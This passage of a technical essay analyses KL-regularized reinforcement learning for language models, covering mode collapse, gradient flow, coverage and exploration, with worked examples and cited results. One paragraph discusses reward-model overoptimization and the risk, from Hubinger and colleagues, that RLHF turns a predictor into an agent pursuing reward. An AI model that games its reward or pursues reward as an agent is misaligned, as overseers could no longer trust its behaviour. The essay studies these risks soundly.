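The same arithmetic indicates when misspecification would matter in a larger model. Suppose one solution makes up 1% of the filtered model. A policy that always gives that solution has a KL divergence 4.6 nats (log 100) higher than one that reproduces the whole filtered model. At β = 0.1, this difference offsets 0.46 of pass rate, so a broad policy can fail far more often and still have the higher J. At β = 0.001, it offsets only 0.0046, so to have the higher J, a network that covers all the solutions must pass almost as often as one that has memorized a single solution.

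### Fitting the filtered model directly

Another way to train a network is to minimize the forward KL divergence from a target distribution. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) did this in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, using the method that Korbak and colleagues discuss as Generative Distributional Control. Their target was the distribution closest to a pretrained model among those that meet stated requirements. A requirement can apply to every text, such as being about sports, or to the whole collection, such as half the texts mentioning a female character. If all the requirements apply to every text, the target is the filtered model.

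For the filtered model, that divergence splits into two parts:

KL(filtered model‖π) = log(1/pass rate of π) + KL(filtered model‖passing responses of π)

The first part grows as the policy fails more often, and the second measures errors in its mix of passing responses. Leaving out a correct solution entirely makes the second part infinite, which is why minimizing forward KL preserves variety. Failures increase forward KL much less. In the bigram experiment, the policy with the lowest forward KL passes 39% of the time, so the first part is 0.94 of its 1.02 nats. The second part is only 0.08 nats because the passing responses are almost in the right proportions. A user who discarded the failures would need about 2.6 attempts per correct answer, compared with 2.9 for the untrained reference model.

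The main difficulty is that minimizing forward KL requires samples from the target. One way to get them is to use rejection sampling from the reference model. Developers can then train the network on the accepted responses as ordinary text. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) shows that this common method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, minimizes the forward KL divergence from the filtered model. Collecting examples takes many samples when the reference model rarely produces an acceptable response, and the network can overfit a fixed set of examples.

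Khalifa and colleagues used importance weights instead. They drew samples from a proposal model and multiplied each sample's gradient by its target weight divided by its probability under the proposal. They didn't need Z, which only rescales the steps. The proposal began as the pretrained model, and they replaced it with the trained policy whenever they estimated that the policy had come closer to the target. Updating the proposal makes sampling more efficient, but a solution the proposal rarely generates will usually contribute nothing, and when it does appear, its importance weight may be enormous.

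*Beyond Mode Collapse* treats exact forward KL as intractable because a route problem with 20 cities, for example, has about 10¹⁸ possible tours. Its method gives each response in a small sampled group a target share proportional to the exponential of its reward, then penalizes the squared difference between that target and the response's length-adjusted share under the policy. This can preserve variety among the sampled solutions, but it can't restore a solution that the policy no longer samples.

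Kruszewski and colleagues chose a compromise. They used α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Apart from constants, each sampled response receives a training weight of

( filtered model's probability / policy's probability )^(1−α)

| Ratio of the two probabilities | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct, too rare in the policy) | 100 | 10 | 1.005 |
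| 1 (correct, at the right frequency) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 (correct, too common in the policy) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low α strongly rewards correct responses that the policy has neglected. Near α = 1, every correct response has almost the same weight, and the method becomes ordinary policy gradient on a pass-or-fail reward. Computing the ratio requires the reference model's pass rate for each problem, which Kruszewski and colleagues estimated from four samples, and using 128 gave no clear advantage. They also capped the weights because training was otherwise unstable when α was about 0.5 or lower. As a result, the low-α runs didn't follow the exact divergence.

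### Evidence from a large transformer

The bigram model fails because it can't condition on the token two positions back. A transformer can condition on all the earlier tokens, so this limit doesn't apply to it. But it may not have enough computation at each token to estimate how likely every possible continuation is to pass.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. They used about 10,000 problems, held back 200 for testing, and trained for 200 steps. They measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 256 attempts did.

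GRPO greatly improved the success rate for one attempt, but the untrained model overtook it by 16 attempts. On one problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. At α = 0.999, the new method matched the precision of the reinforcement learning methods and usually solved more problems when given many attempts. At α = 0.25, it solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method tested, and it still beat the untrained model on single attempts.

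They attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL "within a restricted parametric family" and not to the target, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Their main GRPO run had no KL penalty, so the filtered model scored no higher under its objective than any other policy that always passes. GRPO with β = 0.1, whose objective does minimize reverse KL to π*, improved precision without losing much coverage. Like the run at α = 0.25, it left only three problems that the model could no longer solve. The comparison shows that the training objective affects variety in a 7-billion-parameter model, but not that the model was unable to represent the target.

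If a network can represent the filtered model exactly, every α below 1 has the same optimum, and differences between runs must come from training. Otherwise, each α may have a different optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by starting training at a low α and raising it gradually, but leave the test for future work. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at a high α from the start, the path training takes affects the result. If the two end up alike, the network's limits are the more likely cause of the differences between runs.

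Pass-or-fail rewards allow a more direct measurement. The filtered model gives a passing response probability π₀(y)/p, where p is the reference model's pass rate. One can therefore collect passing responses from the reference model and fit a network π to some of them. Averaging log(π₀(y)/π(y)) over the rest and adding log(1/p) then estimates the forward KL divergence, which Khalifa and colleagues already use to evaluate their models. A value near zero would show that the network can represent the filtered model closely. A large value could mean either that it can't or that training failed to find the right parameters.

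## Whether gradient ascent finds the optimum

A model that can represent π* may still fail to reach it. The easiest case to analyze is a table that stores a separate score θ(y) for each response to one prompt. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′)), summed over all responses y′

With the right scores, the table can represent any distribution in which every response has positive probability, so misspecification is ruled out. Suppose also that we compute the gradient exactly, by summing over all responses, and take very small steps. The scores then follow a smooth path called a gradient flow, where the time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

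### A path made of optima

The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the size of a step. The ordinary gradient uses the change in the scores, while the natural gradient uses the KL divergence between the policies before and after the step.

For the table, the natural gradient has a simple form. The ordinary gradient of the expected reward is Fr, where r is the list of rewards and F is a matrix with π(a)(1 − π(a)) on the diagonal and −π(a)π(b) elsewhere. The same matrix determines the KL divergence that a small change in the scores causes. The natural gradient cancels F, which leaves

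dθ(a)/dt = r(a)

apart from a constant added to every score, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The logarithm of the odds between responses a and b is θ(a) − θ(b), so it changes at the constant rate r(a) − r(b). After time t,

π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(t·r(y)) / Z

This is the optimum for β = 1/t, although the objective contained no penalty. In the earlier example with three responses, the flow passes through the optimum for β = 1 at time 1 and for β = 0.5 at time 2.

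With a penalty, the policy follows the same curve but comes to a halt. Let u be the change since the start in the log odds between a and b. The reward pushes u up at the rate r(a) − r(b), and the penalty pulls it back at the rate βu, so

u(t) = ( (r(a) − r(b))/β ) · (1 − exp(−βt))

At time t, the policy is therefore the exact optimum for a penalty strength of β/(1 − exp(−βt)). For β = 0.1, that is 0.158 at time 10 and 0.105 at time 30. Under the natural gradient, stopping early and applying a penalty produce the same family of policies. Reward and divergence measured during such a run would lie on the curve of optima, as they must for the formula's square-root relation to describe training.

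### The ordinary gradient and two good answers

Developers of language models usually follow the ordinary gradient, with an optimizer such as Adam that rescales the steps. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyze this gradient for the table. Without a penalty, each score changes at the rate

dθ(a)/dt = π(a) (r(a) − E[r])

The extra factor π(a) makes gradient ascent adjust likely responses faster than unlikely ones. If two responses earn the same above-average reward, training raises the odds of the likelier one relative to the other, whereas the optimum leaves their relative odds unchanged.

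With a pass-or-fail reward, we can work out how far this goes. Write q for the pass rate and S for the sum of exp(θ) over all responses. For a passing answer a,

d exp(−θ(a))/dt = −exp(−θ(a)) π(a) (1 − q) = −(1 − q)/S

The right-hand side is the same for every passing answer, so the difference in exp(−θ) between any two of them never changes. As the pass rate approaches 1, exp(−θ) goes to zero for the likeliest passing answer and settles at a positive value for the rest. The likeliest answer ends with all the probability. (Answers that tie exactly for first place share it equally.)

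In the earlier mathematics problem, the reference model gives a common solution 9% of the time, a rare one 1% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. The table treats all wrong answers as one response.

| Pass rate | Odds of common to rare under the flow | Rare solution under the flow | Rare solution under the optimum with that pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 9 to 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 25 to 1 | 1.9% | 5% |
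| 90% | 73 to 1 | 1.2% | 9% |
| 99% | 238 to 1 | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 99.9% | 755 to 1 | 0.13% | 9.99% |

The rare solution first becomes more likely, then falls below its starting probability. The optimal policy would not show this fall, because under a pass-or-fail reward it gives every passing response at least its starting probability. Training can therefore lose correct solutions to the training problems even without sampling noise or a limited network.

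### Adding the penalty

With the penalty, the modified score R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) replaces the reward:

dθ(a)/dt = π(a) (R(a) − E[R])

The flow stops only where each response has either zero probability or an R equal to the average. Finite scores give every response positive probability, so R must be the same for all responses. Solving for π gives π₀ exp(r/β)/Z, so π* is the only interior rest point (one where every response has positive probability). At π*, R equals β log Z for every response, so the advantage is zero in every sample, not just on average.

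The flow also has rest points at the boundary, where some responses have zero probability and the others keep the odds given by the formula. The flow can't reach such a policy with finite scores, but it can stay close to one for a long time. This is because, as a response becomes rare, the penalty raises its R only in proportion to log(1/π(a)), while the factor π(a) shrinks much faster.

Two equally rewarded answers that share all the probability show how weak the pull becomes. If L is their log odds and L* the value at the optimum, then

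dL/dt = −2β π(a) π(b) (L − L*)

Under the natural gradient, the log-odds L of a over b changes at the rate −β(L − L*), where L* is its optimal value. The ordinary gradient multiplies this rate by 2π(a)π(b). At odds of 755 to 1, that factor is about 1/380, so the ordinary gradient corrects the odds about 380 times more slowly.

### How long convergence takes

Mei and colleagues prove that the table does converge. Their penalized objective adds τ times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. A KL penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus a fixed change in the rewards, because

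r − β log(π/π₀) = (r + β log π₀) − β log π

Their result therefore extends to the KL penalty with different constants. The proof has three steps:

1. The optimal scores are r/τ, up to a constant. With a step size η of at most 1/τ, each update multiplies the distance from them by at most 1 − τη·m, where m is the smallest probability of any response at that moment.
2. Because τ is positive, m never falls below some positive number c during the run.
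3. The objective's shortfall after t steps is therefore at most a constant times exp(−2τηc(t − 1)).

Mathematicians call this a linear rate, meaning that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining bound. But c can't exceed the smallest probability in the table. The early GPT-2 experiments had more than 10¹¹² possible continuations, so the smallest probability is below 10⁻¹¹², and the bound would need more than 10¹¹¹ steps to shrink by a factor of e. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a run of practical length, though real training can be much faster because responses that rare hardly affect J.

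Mei and colleagues prove that, without a bonus or penalty, the shortfall is at most 1/(c²t), where c is now the lowest probability that the best response has during training. They also prove that the shortfall in every run is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the reward gap between the best and second-best responses. One of their examples has three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 is close to the best one after 100 steps. A policy that starts with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best response. In the second case, that response starts out five times as likely as the best one, and its score at first rises more than four times as fast.

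They suggest starting with the entropy bonus and removing it once the best response has become the most likely, so that the second stage no longer depends on the original starting point. The number of steps they allow for the first stage grows like exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, before other factors are included.

Gradient ascent can be slower on tasks with many successive decisions. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, describes problems in which the softmax policy gradient takes exponential time or longer to get within even a constant distance of the best value. This again happens because the best action has a probability close to zero.

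### Shared parameters

A network doesn't have a separate score for each response. Write g(y) for the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the network's parameters. Following the gradient of J changes the log-probability of a response y at the rate

E[ (R(y′) − E[R]) g(y)·g(y′) ]

where the average is over responses y′ drawn from the policy. Rewarding one response also raises others whose gradients point in a similar direction, including some that deserve no reward.

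The argument that gradient ascent has only one stopping point also fails for a network. Gradient ascent stops when E[(R − E[R]) g] is zero, which is one equation per parameter. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues checked against the formula has 124 million parameters and far more possible continuations. R can therefore differ between responses while the gradient is zero, and such a policy may be a local maximum of J. Even for the table, expected reward isn't concave in the scores, as Mei and colleagues show with an example. Gradient ascent still works there because the gradient at finite scores is zero only at the optimum.

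### When every sample earns the same reward

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) identifies another obstacle. If the rewards for a model's responses to a prompt have a small standard deviation, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, however much the policy could still improve. The proof combines the expected-reward objective with the softmax that produces token probabilities.

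Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts. At β = 0.05, the optimum solves it 99.8% of the time. But the reward's standard deviation under the reference model is only 0.001, and in a table with one passing and one failing response, gradient ascent initially changes each score at a rate of only 0.000001. The KL penalty doesn't help at first, because log(π/π₀) starts at zero for every response.

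The slowdown is severe even without sampling error. The following times are for that two-response table with no penalty.

| Starting pass rate | Time to reach 50%, ordinary gradient | Time to reach 50%, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001% | 500,013 | 13.8 |

Using PPO or Adam doesn't remove the problem. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* proves that the expected gradient under PPO also vanishes. Adam can enlarge the gradient of a whole batch, but prompts whose rewards barely vary still contribute almost nothing to it compared with the others. A run can therefore improve greatly on some prompts while the policy stays near the reference model on others, even though β is the same for all of them.

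In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found the same slowdown in a model that chooses a strategy before answering. They derived an equation for the probability u of choosing a valid strategy. When β is small, u grows at a rate proportional to [u(1 − u)]², as the pass rate does in the two-response table, so doubling a small u makes it grow about four times as fast.

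### The same objective from two starting points

Dymetman's bigram policy collapsed partly because it couldn't represent the filtered model. He repeated the experiment, again with exact gradients, using a full trigram model, whose third token can depend on both earlier ones. This class contains the target. When β was small, the policy still collapsed if training started from the reference model, but it collapsed much less if training started from the policy trained at a moderate β. He reports this in a short remark, without figures.

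His explanation is that the steep gradient of the pass rate moves the policy toward a single sequence before it can get near the filtered model. The mathematics problem shows why a better start would help. Suppose training begins at the optimum for β = 0.228, which passes 90% of the time and keeps the odds at 9 to 1. If training then follows the ordinary gradient without a penalty until the pass rate is 99.9%, the odds reach 85 to 1. Starting from the reference model, they reach 755 to 1 at the same pass rate. The first run needs a smaller increase in pass rate, so the odds in favor of the likelier solution grow less.

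The collapsed policies that Dymetman describes as lying in a basin are probably not true local maxima. In a full trigram model, the scores after each prefix are free parameters, so the rest-point argument applies prefix by prefix and leaves π* as the only interior rest point. More likely, training moves away from the collapsed policies very slowly. His bigram runs took 8,000 steps of size 0.1, or 800 units of time. If two equally good answers have current odds of 1,000 to 1 and target odds of 2 to 1, then at β = 0.01 their log odds would fall by about 0.1 in that time, but they need to fall by 6.2.

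This is a minimal case of path dependence. Both runs use the same objective, model class and exact gradient, without randomness, but they end with different policies because they start from different points. A much longer run might bring the policies together, but developers deploy the policy they have when training stops.

### Choosing among strategies

Cheng and colleagues prove convergence for a model with some shared parameters. Its policy first chooses a reasoning strategy from a fixed list, then gives an answer. Each prompt has fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights on them. For a fixed β, gradient flow converges exponentially, at a rate that depends on β, to a reweighted version of the starting policy on every training prompt. The proof requires that different training prompts have orthogonal features, so that learning on one doesn't affect another, and that there are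 enough features to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The result depends on whether training converges before β goes to zero. If training converges at a positive β and β then goes to zero, the valid strategies keep their initial odds relative to one another. If β is zero from the start, Cheng and colleagues state that the policy collapses to the valid strategies with the highest initial probability, as in the table. A run with a very small β and a limited number of steps may resemble the second case much more than the first, because the penalty takes a long time to restore the initial odds.

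The limit that Cheng and colleagues derive also differs from the filtered model. When the policy chooses a strategy, the training rule penalizes changes in the strategy probabilities but not the later changes in the answers. Suppose a model starts by choosing equally often between two valid strategies, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. The filtered model uses the first strategy 90% of the time, because 90% of the original successes came from it. In the limit, training makes both strategies succeed and leaves each with a probability of one half.

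On new prompts, the result depends on how much their features overlap with those of the training prompts. As β goes to zero, the model uses only the strategies with the most support. A strategy's support is the sum of the new prompt's overlaps with the training prompts on which that strategy is valid. Suppose a new problem has an overlap of 1 with a training problem that algebra or exhaustive search can solve, and 0.5 with one that only search can solve. Search has a support of 1.5 and algebra has 1, so the model always uses search. If the new problem needs algebra, the model never solves it. Training reaches its optimum on every training prompt here, but the formula is of little use for predicting what the model does on other prompts.

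Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies of Qwen3-14B-Base before and after GRPO training on mathematics, using 240 questions and 16 responses to each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Both findings are compatible with reweighting existing strategies, since 16 samples can easily miss a rare one. Neither finding shows whether training kept the original odds among valid strategies, because the filtered model also loses strategies that fail.

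### Does the update rule cause collapse?

Turner and Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attribute mode collapse to the advantage that policy gradient methods use. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The two start out equally likely, and the baseline is always the most recent reward. Whenever "wedding" follows "party", its advantage is 0.5, so its probability rises again. The same reward can therefore keep pushing the policy toward "wedding" without limit.

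Their alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), gives each completion its own baseline, the reward the program has learned to predict for that completion. Once this prediction is correct, the completion receives no further reinforcement.

| Episode | Completion | Usual advantage | Probability of "wedding" | ACTDE | Probability of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
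| 2 | party | −0.5 | 82% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | party | 0 | 82% | 0 | 62% |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | 88% | 0 | 62% |

Under ACTDE, each completion's score rises by exactly its reward, so the policy ends at π₀ exp(r)/Z. This is the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1, reached without a KL penalty.

One commenter objected that the baseline oscillates because the example sets the value estimate's learning rate to 1, and that the definition of the advantage is sound. Turner agreed that a constant learning rate is a problem but noted that ACTDE converges even with a constant rate. Another blamed poor exploration. A third pointed out that total collapse is sometimes desirable, for instance when the policy collapses away from a harmful action.

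The exact flow supports the first objection. Even with a perfect baseline, training without a penalty moves toward always choosing "wedding", because that policy has the highest expected reward. The oscillation changes only the path to that policy. With a penalty at β = 1, the usual advantage stops changing the policy at 62%, where both completions have the same R. Turner and Einhorn's argument therefore applies mainly to training with little or no penalty.

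ACTDE also did worse in a network than in the table. Einhorn trained a three-layer transformer to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which was the best strategy. ACTDE kept a mixed strategy, but its results varied from trial to trial and seemed to drift toward choosing both moves equally often rather than toward the distribution that the rewards imply. Turner later wrote that evidence had led him to think RLHF was less responsible for collapse in language models than he had believed, though he still considered the analysis correct under its assumptions.

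### Stopping early or paying a penalty

Early stopping and a KL penalty give the same policies under the natural gradient, but not under the ordinary gradient. The KL divergence from the reference model is a poor measure of how much the policies differ. If unpenalized training on the mathematics problem stops at a pass rate of 99.9%, the divergence is 2.39 nats. The optimum with the same pass rate has a divergence of 2.29 nats, but it produces the rare solution about 75 times as often.

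Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the two approaches in their 2022 study of reward-model overoptimization. According to Hubinger and colleagues in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the study found that training with an explicit penalty gave more measured reward at the same KL divergence but no more true reward. The higher measured reward is expected if the penalty brings the policy closer to π*, which has the highest possible measured reward for its divergence. The lack of improvement in true reward suggests that the extra measured reward was mostly error.

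Hubinger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that having some KL control matters but its form doesn't matter much. They add that the higher measured reward implies a different policy, which might behave differently on new inputs even if its true reward is the same.

More recent evidence makes the penalty look more important for variety. In Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean experiments, GRPO kept much more coverage with a penalty than without one. The experiments didn't compare the two at equal divergence, so they don't show whether stopping the unpenalized run earlier would have worked as well. The exact flow suggests that stopping earlier would help only partly, because the odds between correct solutions start shifting at the first step.

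Path dependence can also help developers. Hubinger and colleagues think RLHF is more likely to leave the model a text predictor, rather than turn it into an agent that pursues reward, if the result depends strongly on the path, because training starts from a predictor. If the result depends little on the path, training may instead settle on the simplest model that earns high reward, and a simple agent could be less complex than a predictor with a complicated condition. To keep the model a predictor, they suggest using a KL penalty or mixing further pretraining into the reinforcement learning.

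## What finite sampling misses

In the earlier example of a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 solves it 99.8% of the time, but gradient ascent starts very slowly even with exact averages. A real run estimates those averages from samples, so it may not start at all. If it draws 100,000 samples from the reference model, about nine times in ten none of them solves the problem. Every advantage is then 0, so the estimated gradient is exactly zero.

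The same 100,000 samples also give a useless estimate of Z, whose true value is 486. If they miss the good response, the estimate is 1. If they include it once, its weight of exp(1/β), about 485 million, raises the estimate to about 4,850. The estimates average 486 over many runs, but no single run can come close. Rejection sampling would draw from π* exactly, but it would need about a million draws per accepted response.

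### Coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimum raises any response's probability:

C = max π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x), over all prompts and responses

A large C means poor coverage, where the optimum makes likely the responses that the reference model rarely gives. For a single prompt, C equals exp(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest reward. Rejection sampling needs C draws on average per accepted response.

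With pass-or-fail rewards, C is the optimum's pass rate divided by the reference model's pass rate, p. C cannot exceed 1/p or exp(1/β).

| Reference pass rate | β | Pass rate of the optimum | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 60% | 60 |
| 1% | 0.05 | over 99.99% | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 0.2 | 0.015% | 148 |
| 0.0001% | 0.1 | 2.2% | 21,600 |
| 0.0001% | 0.05 | 99.8% | 998,000 |

A strong penalty keeps C small because the optimum then puts little probability on rare responses. In the one-in-a-million example, missing the good response lowers J by 0.31 at β = 0.05 but by only 0.002 at β = 0.1.

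When coverage is poor, ordinary training can need many more reward labels. Online DPO, for instance, repeatedly fits a policy to the data so far, samples two responses from it and scores them. Foster and colleagues cite a proof by Xie and colleagues that this method can need on the order of C labels. They call its exploration passive because it does nothing to make untested responses more likely.

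*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar result for policy gradient without a KL penalty. In its setting, each prompt has one correct response, and the model's features are frozen, so training adjusts only the last layer. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a variant of policy gradient raises that probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, where γ measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones. No method can do much better in the worst case. If the base model guesses at random, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the response, so the number of queries can grow exponentially too.

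*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests this on real models by rewarding a single target string, after supervised fine-tuning to raise or lower the string's initial probability. Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5% and learned the string after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. At that rate, the string should turn up about once in 200 samples, so a complete absence of examples may not explain the failure. Slow learning from a low starting probability could also contribute. Under exact gradient flow, a two-response table that starts at 0.5% takes about six times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 3.5%.

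### How a response disappears

Training on finite samples can also lose responses that the reference model gives often. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, the reference model gives each half the time, and both earn a reward of 1. The optimum also gives each half the time. If training has reduced the second solution's probability to one in a million, restoring the even split would raise J by about β log 2, or 0.035 at β = 0.05.

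A typical batch now contains only the first solution. Every sample has the same reward and the same log ratio to the reference model, log 2, so every advantage is 0. The estimated penalty of 0.69 nats is correct, but the batch gives no gradient for reducing it. This happens even when the penalty estimator is unbiased, and some common estimators are biased.

If the second solution is sampled, its log ratio of −13.1 raises its modified score to 1.66, compared with 0.97 for the first, so the update strongly favors it. But with batches of 1,024, that happens about once in 980 batches. A run of 2 million samples, the length of the style runs of Ziegler and colleagues, would draw it about twice.

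The average of these updates over enough batches matches the exact gradient, which is already weak near such a policy. In a finite run, the few draws of the second solution may come too late or not at all. The two solutions are interchangeable in this example, so the random seed determines which one a run loses. Similar randomness may explain why some runs by GX-Chen and colleagues settled on the answer 2 when the base model preferred 1.

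Samples from the reference model would reveal the loss of the second solution, because half of them would be that solution. A forward KL penalty, averaged over those samples, would be about 6.2 nats. This penalty would not help with a response that is rare under both models.

Recording more about each sample doesn't solve the problem either. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, considers two models that behave identically except after certain prefixes (a prefix is the beginning of a response). Someone who samples whole responses from one of them has to work out which model it is. The total variation distance between the two possible sets of observations is at most

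number of samples × probability that a sample reaches one of those prefixes

With 100,000 samples and a probability of one in a million, the distance is at most 0.1. The bound holds even if the observer records the full next-token distribution at every position the samples visit. But the observer can detect a loss from those distributions if it begins at a position the samples visit often, such as the first token of the response. Even then, the gradient that would restore the lost token is weak.

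### What an exploration bonus adds

A learner can avoid passive exploration by favoring responses it knows little about. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a method that does this:

1. Sample a response to a new prompt from the current policy and observe a noisy reward.
2. Fit a reward function to all the observations so far by least squares.
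3. Add a bonus to the estimated reward of each response. The bonus is large where reward functions that fit the data still disagree.
4. Make the next policy the exact optimum for this increased reward, π₀ exp((estimate + bonus)/β)/Z.

At β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.5 makes a response about 22,000 times as likely as an otherwise equal response with no bonus. Ordinary policy gradient has no such bonus, so it favors a response only after that response is sampled and earns a good reward.

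The theorem bounds the regret, the total shortfall in J over T rounds. By the identity derived earlier, regret is also a sum of divergences from the optimum:

Regret(T) = Σ ( J(π*) − J(π_t) ) = β Σ KL(π_t‖π*), summed over rounds and averaged over prompts

Zhao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ)

N is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension d measures how often a learner that fits all the earlier data can still mispredict new data. Without regularization, regret typically grows with √T. Between a thousand rounds and a million, √T grows about 32-fold, while log T doubles.

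The improvement comes from the curvature that the KL term gives J near its maximum. A small error in the estimated reward causes a shortfall proportional to the square of the error. Typical errors shrink like 1/√t, so the shortfalls shrink like 1/t and add up to about log T.

This is the strongest positive result on whether learning from samples approaches π*, but its assumptions remove most of the obstacles that a network faces:

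- The true average reward belongs to a known class of functions with values between 0 and 1.
- Prompts come independently from a fixed distribution.
- A planning oracle, a hypothetical subroutine, carries out step 4 exactly. There is no network that might fail to represent the new policy or to reach it by gradient ascent.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) relaxes the assumption about the reward class by enlarging the bonus to account for the class's error. It covers only misspecified rewards, so it doesn't solve the problem of a network that can't represent π*.

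The bonus helps most when one observation is informative about many responses. Suppose instead that the reference model chooses evenly among a million unrelated responses, only one of which earns a reward. Finding that response by sampling from the reference model would take a million tries on average, and even an ideal bonus that ruled out each failure after one try would only reduce this to half a million.

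Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that this dependence is unavoidable. For K unrelated responses, the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as (K/β) log T when the penalty is strong enough, and as √(KT) when it is weak. Their method gives each response a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of times it has come up, and its regret nearly matches both rates. The method's logarithmic bound applies once T exceeds K/β², which is 400 million samples for a million responses and β = 0.05.

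### Relying on the penalty to explore

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that a learner can drop the bonus and still get logarithmic regret. The result relies on the formula's lower bound on each response's probability, which is exp(−1/β) times the reference probability when rewards are between 0 and 1. The learner therefore keeps sampling every response the reference model produces, at least occasionally.

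Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from this kind of guarantee. Their bound on regret is

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ)

up to a constant. The exponential factor appears because the responses that matter for the shortfall may be much rarer in the data than under the policy used to measure it. A bonus avoids this factor by ensuring that errors matter only on responses the current policy samples. The factor is 7.4 at β = 1 but about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.05. Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under a strong penalty and a bonus has the better one under a weak penalty.

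Unlike ordinary policy gradient, greedy sampling keeps all past rewards and rebuilds the policy from π₀ in every round. If an early error makes a good response rare, a better reward estimate immediately restores its probability. Policy gradient starts each update from the current policy, so it usually has to sample the response again before it can restore it.

### Few labels, many draws

An exploration bonus can reduce the number of reward labels needed without making good responses easier to find. Foster and colleagues therefore count how many responses the learner scores separately from how many it draws from the model. They study policies proportional to π₀ exp(s/β), where s is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response. Because responses share these features, scoring one can reveal the rewards of others the learner has never drawn. XPO, a version of online DPO with an exploration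 bonus, needs a number of labels that grows with d² and doesn't depend on C.

They then prove that the number of draws does depend on C. Their worst case hides one good response among many. A learner can search for the right weights, which takes exponentially many draws in d, or sample from the reference model until the good response appears. Unless it scores at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of draws it needs is at least a constant times the smallest of

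exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)) and C

When β = 0.05 and d is at least 8,000, the first two terms are at least 22,000. The bound therefore guarantees that the one-in-a-million example requires many draws, though the guaranteed minimum is less than a million.

SpannerSampling draws many pairs of responses from the reference model but requests rewards only for pairs whose features are new. It then fits a reward function, ignores its predictions where it has too little data, and samples by rejection from the reference model. The number of reward labels doesn't depend on C, but the number of draws does. The finished policy still needs about C draws for each response it gives, because it never learns to produce the rare response directly.

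Foster and colleagues also prove a limit on bonuses added to the training loss. If a learner explores only with policies from the class it trains, no method can keep both the number of labels and the running time manageable in every case. The proof assumes a standard conjecture about how hard logical problems are to solve.

Building a response in stages can reduce the sampling needed. Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens, and the reference model gives each correct token a probability of one half. The whole answer has a probability of about one in a million, but an optimum that always gives this answer only has to double each token's probability. Foster and colleagues show that if a method can return to partial responses, the sampling it needs can depend on the largest token-level ratio, here 2, instead of on C. Their method requires that a next-token model with their linear features can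 represent π*, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

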